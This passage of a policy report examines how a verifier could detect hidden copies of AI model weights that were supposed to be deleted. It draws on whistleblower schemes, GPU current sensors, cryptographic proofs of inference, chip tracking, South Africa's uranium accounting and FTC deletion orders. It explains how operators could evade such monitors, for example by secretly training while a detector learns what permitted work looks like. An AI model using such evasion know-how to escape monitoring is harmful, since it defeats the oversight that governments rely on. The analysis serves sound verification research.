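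The tools for keeping such a record are also not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey of the field by a blogger who writes as a non-expert. In the blogger's view, an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

If two states began keeping custody records now, the records could cover models whose training had not yet started. For an older model, monitoring could only make it harder to take out further copies.

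### People who would know about a copy

One engineer can copy a file, but a government that plans to use a secret copy will usually need other people to authorise it, store it and know how to run it. Any of them might tell the verifier that the copy exists.

Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. They suggest guaranteeing asylum to people who report violations and giving them reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. Interviews would take place in neutral locations, with guarantees for the interviewees' safety.

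Baker and colleagues would also let employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations. This would matter for a deletion agreement because an engineer who knows about a backup may not know that the employer failed to declare it. Baker and colleagues also suggest financial rewards, anonymous reporting, and regular in-person meetings between employees and the verifier, so that the employer can't easily prevent contact. Inspectors would keep to an agreed list of questions to protect other secrets.

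They describe the effectiveness of all these methods as unclear because it depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal those people are. The analysis concerns projects that use thousands of chips for months. The published contributor lists for leading models are long, with 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. But hundreds of people may help train a model without knowing that a few colleagues later kept a copy.

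Suppose that 20 people know about a hidden copy, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them reports it within five years is

1 − 0.98^(20 × 5) ≈ 87%.

The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows how much depends on the size of the group:

| People who know | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
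|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 26% | 45% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% | 98% |

The assumption of independence is doubtful. The prover would choose these people for their loyalty, and they would work under the same surveillance and fear the same punishment. If the secret police arrested one person on suspicion of talking, the others would all become more cautious. People who have kept a secret for four years may also be less likely than average to reveal it in the fifth.

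Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the prover has chosen the group so carefully and frightened them so much that nobody will ever talk, and that otherwise each person has a 4% chance of reporting the copy each year. The average annual chance per person is still 2%, but the chance of a report within five years falls from 87% to 0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰), or about 49%.

Unlike a successful erasure test, silence from the staff can lower the verifier's estimate of the risk. Suppose the verifier again starts by thinking that there is a 30% chance of a hidden copy. If 20 people would have known about any copy and nobody has reported one after five years, the chance falls to

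0.3 × 0.13 / (0.3 × 0.13 + 0.7) ≈ 5%

with independent decisions, and to about 18% in the example with a possibly silent group. This assumes that nobody makes false reports. In practice, an employee could be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the verifier would need a way to follow up, such as the right to search a named building.

Intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without the prover's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But an agency may not want to reveal how it found out, which makes its evidence hard for other countries to check.

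Documents provide weaker evidence. An auditor can check whether an organisation's spending matches its stated activities, and Baker and colleagues point out that accounts are harder to forge when employees might expose the forgery. An audit might uncover payments for an undeclared data centre, but it is unlikely to uncover a portable drive, which any office might buy for ordinary reasons.

Evidence from people may also become scarcer. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed to develop and run AI. They suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A prover could remove that training, but the people it needed to do so could become whistleblowers.

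### Signs that a hidden model is running

A hidden copy has little value unless somebody eventually runs it, which requires chips and electricity. If the verifier monitors the data centre where those chips are, it can look for undeclared work in several ways.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current drawn by a GPU using a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures changes in the current without cutting the wire. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training a model or running one. Only idling and running a model counted as permitted, and a program learned what the current looked like during those two activities, without needing examples of forbidden training.

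The program then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which training took place, even when Kimpson tried five ways of disguising it. In one test, the GPU alternated between training and declared work. The program detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The operator could defeat the test by secretly training a model while the program was learning what permitted work looks like.

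The study shows that an outside sensor can tell training from other work on a declared GPU. Its main limitation for retired models is that it counted running a model as permitted work, so it does not show that the sensor could tell a retired model from an approved one when both are answering questions.

Provable inference addresses that question more directly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes this approach, in which a company commits to a model and then gives a cryptographic proof that a particular answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. It developed its prototype, FlashProve, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

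*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. FlashProve could prove about 110 tokens per second on a single H100 GPU. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB and took about 17 seconds to check.

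Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Cankaya's monitoring system would need proofs for only a random sample of recorded work. If the prover had to prove one answer in every thousand, the proofs would add about 7% to the GPU time of running the model normally.

A proof of this kind shows that an approved model produced a particular answer. The company could still run a retired model on another machine, or on the same one at another time, and not provide proofs for that model's answers. To rule this out on declared hardware, the verifier would have to combine the proofs with a tap that records all outgoing data and an account of how GPU time was used.

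Neither method can detect an idle copy, and both cover only the hardware where the verifier has installed sensors or can demand proofs.

Finding undeclared hardware is especially difficult because a copy needs so little of it. Scher and Thiergart think that controlling every group of chips able to run a model may be feasible, though very difficult, if the model needs more than 64 of the most advanced chips. They think such control is probably infeasible if the model can run on consumer hardware. The example model at 4 bits per parameter fits in the memory of seven 80 GB GPUs. Fewer GPUs can be enough, because software can load a model into a GPU one part at a time. FlashProve does this with Llama 4 Maverick on a single GPU, using about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

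Baker and colleagues list satellite images, including infrared, and information from suppliers among the ways to find hidden data centres. These methods might find a building with thousands of chips but could easily miss a single server. Tracking every advanced chip from the factory would work better in principle. However, Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 GPUs in 2024, so a prover that diverted eight would be hiding less than one in 180,000.

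The verifier could also watch for the effects of using the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that economic data, scientific publications and public discussion could indicate how much a country is gaining from AI. Such evidence would be more likely to reveal heavy use across an economy than occasional use by a small military team. If the prover kept the copy only in case the treaty collapsed, there might be no effects to observe before then.

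### South Africa's nuclear material

Inspectors have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, and inspectors had to check whether the list was complete. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the weapons programme publicly until March 1993.

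The inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, then compared the result with the declared stock. They also visited sites and spoke to people who had worked on the programme. In 1993, the IAEA reported that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration.

The method works because enrichment does not create uranium-235, the isotope used in the bombs. It only separates it from the rest of the uranium, so whatever enters the plant must end up in the product, the waste or the equipment. One bomb of the South African design needed roughly 55 kg of highly enriched uranium. If the product is 90% uranium-235, natural uranium contains 0.711% and the waste still contains 0.3%, the plant needs

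55 × (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 12,000 kg

of natural uranium for each bomb. Almost all of it remains as waste that inspectors can weigh and sample. To hide one bomb's worth of material, a state would have to falsify years of records about tonnes of uranium in a way that still matched the waste.

A verifier could compare the electricity and computing time recorded for a training run with the declared checkpoints, and might discover that the prover had trained a model it never declared. But the records would not show how many copies there were, because copying a file uses up no material and leaves the original unchanged, so the same training run can produce any number of copies.

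South Africa also had bomb designs, which could be copied. It destroyed most of its technical documents on the weapons before de Klerk's announcement. The inspectors could account for the uranium, but they had no comparable way to show that nobody had kept a copy of a drawing. A kept copy mattered less because a state cannot build a bomb without the uranium. Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only ordinary computer hardware to run the model, and that is much easier to obtain than highly enriched uranium.

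South Africa wanted the inspectors to believe it and offered them wide access. A prover hiding a copy would have reason to limit access, although refusing a reasonable request would look suspicious.

### Deletion orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models and algorithms built with improperly obtained data. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, over claims that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. A 2022 settlement with the company formerly known as Weight Watchers imposed a similar requirement over a health app that had collected children's data.

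A company shows that it has complied by giving the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it has deleted the material. The FTC can later demand records and further reports, and a company that breaks an order faces financial penalties. The orders do not require a cryptographic proof or a search of every drive.

This relies on the courts for deterrence. The person who signs the statement risks prosecution if it is false, and a former employee can report the falsehood to the FTC. The orders also aim to stop a company from profiting from the data. A company that secretly kept a face recognition model could profit only by selling it or using it in a product, and customers, competitors or employees might then notice.

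A sworn statement is much weaker evidence between rival states. An official who lied on a government's orders would have little to fear from that government's courts, and the other state could not compel witnesses to testify. A state could also benefit from a copy without selling anything. Even an honest official can swear only to what they know, and they may not know that an engineer took a copy home.
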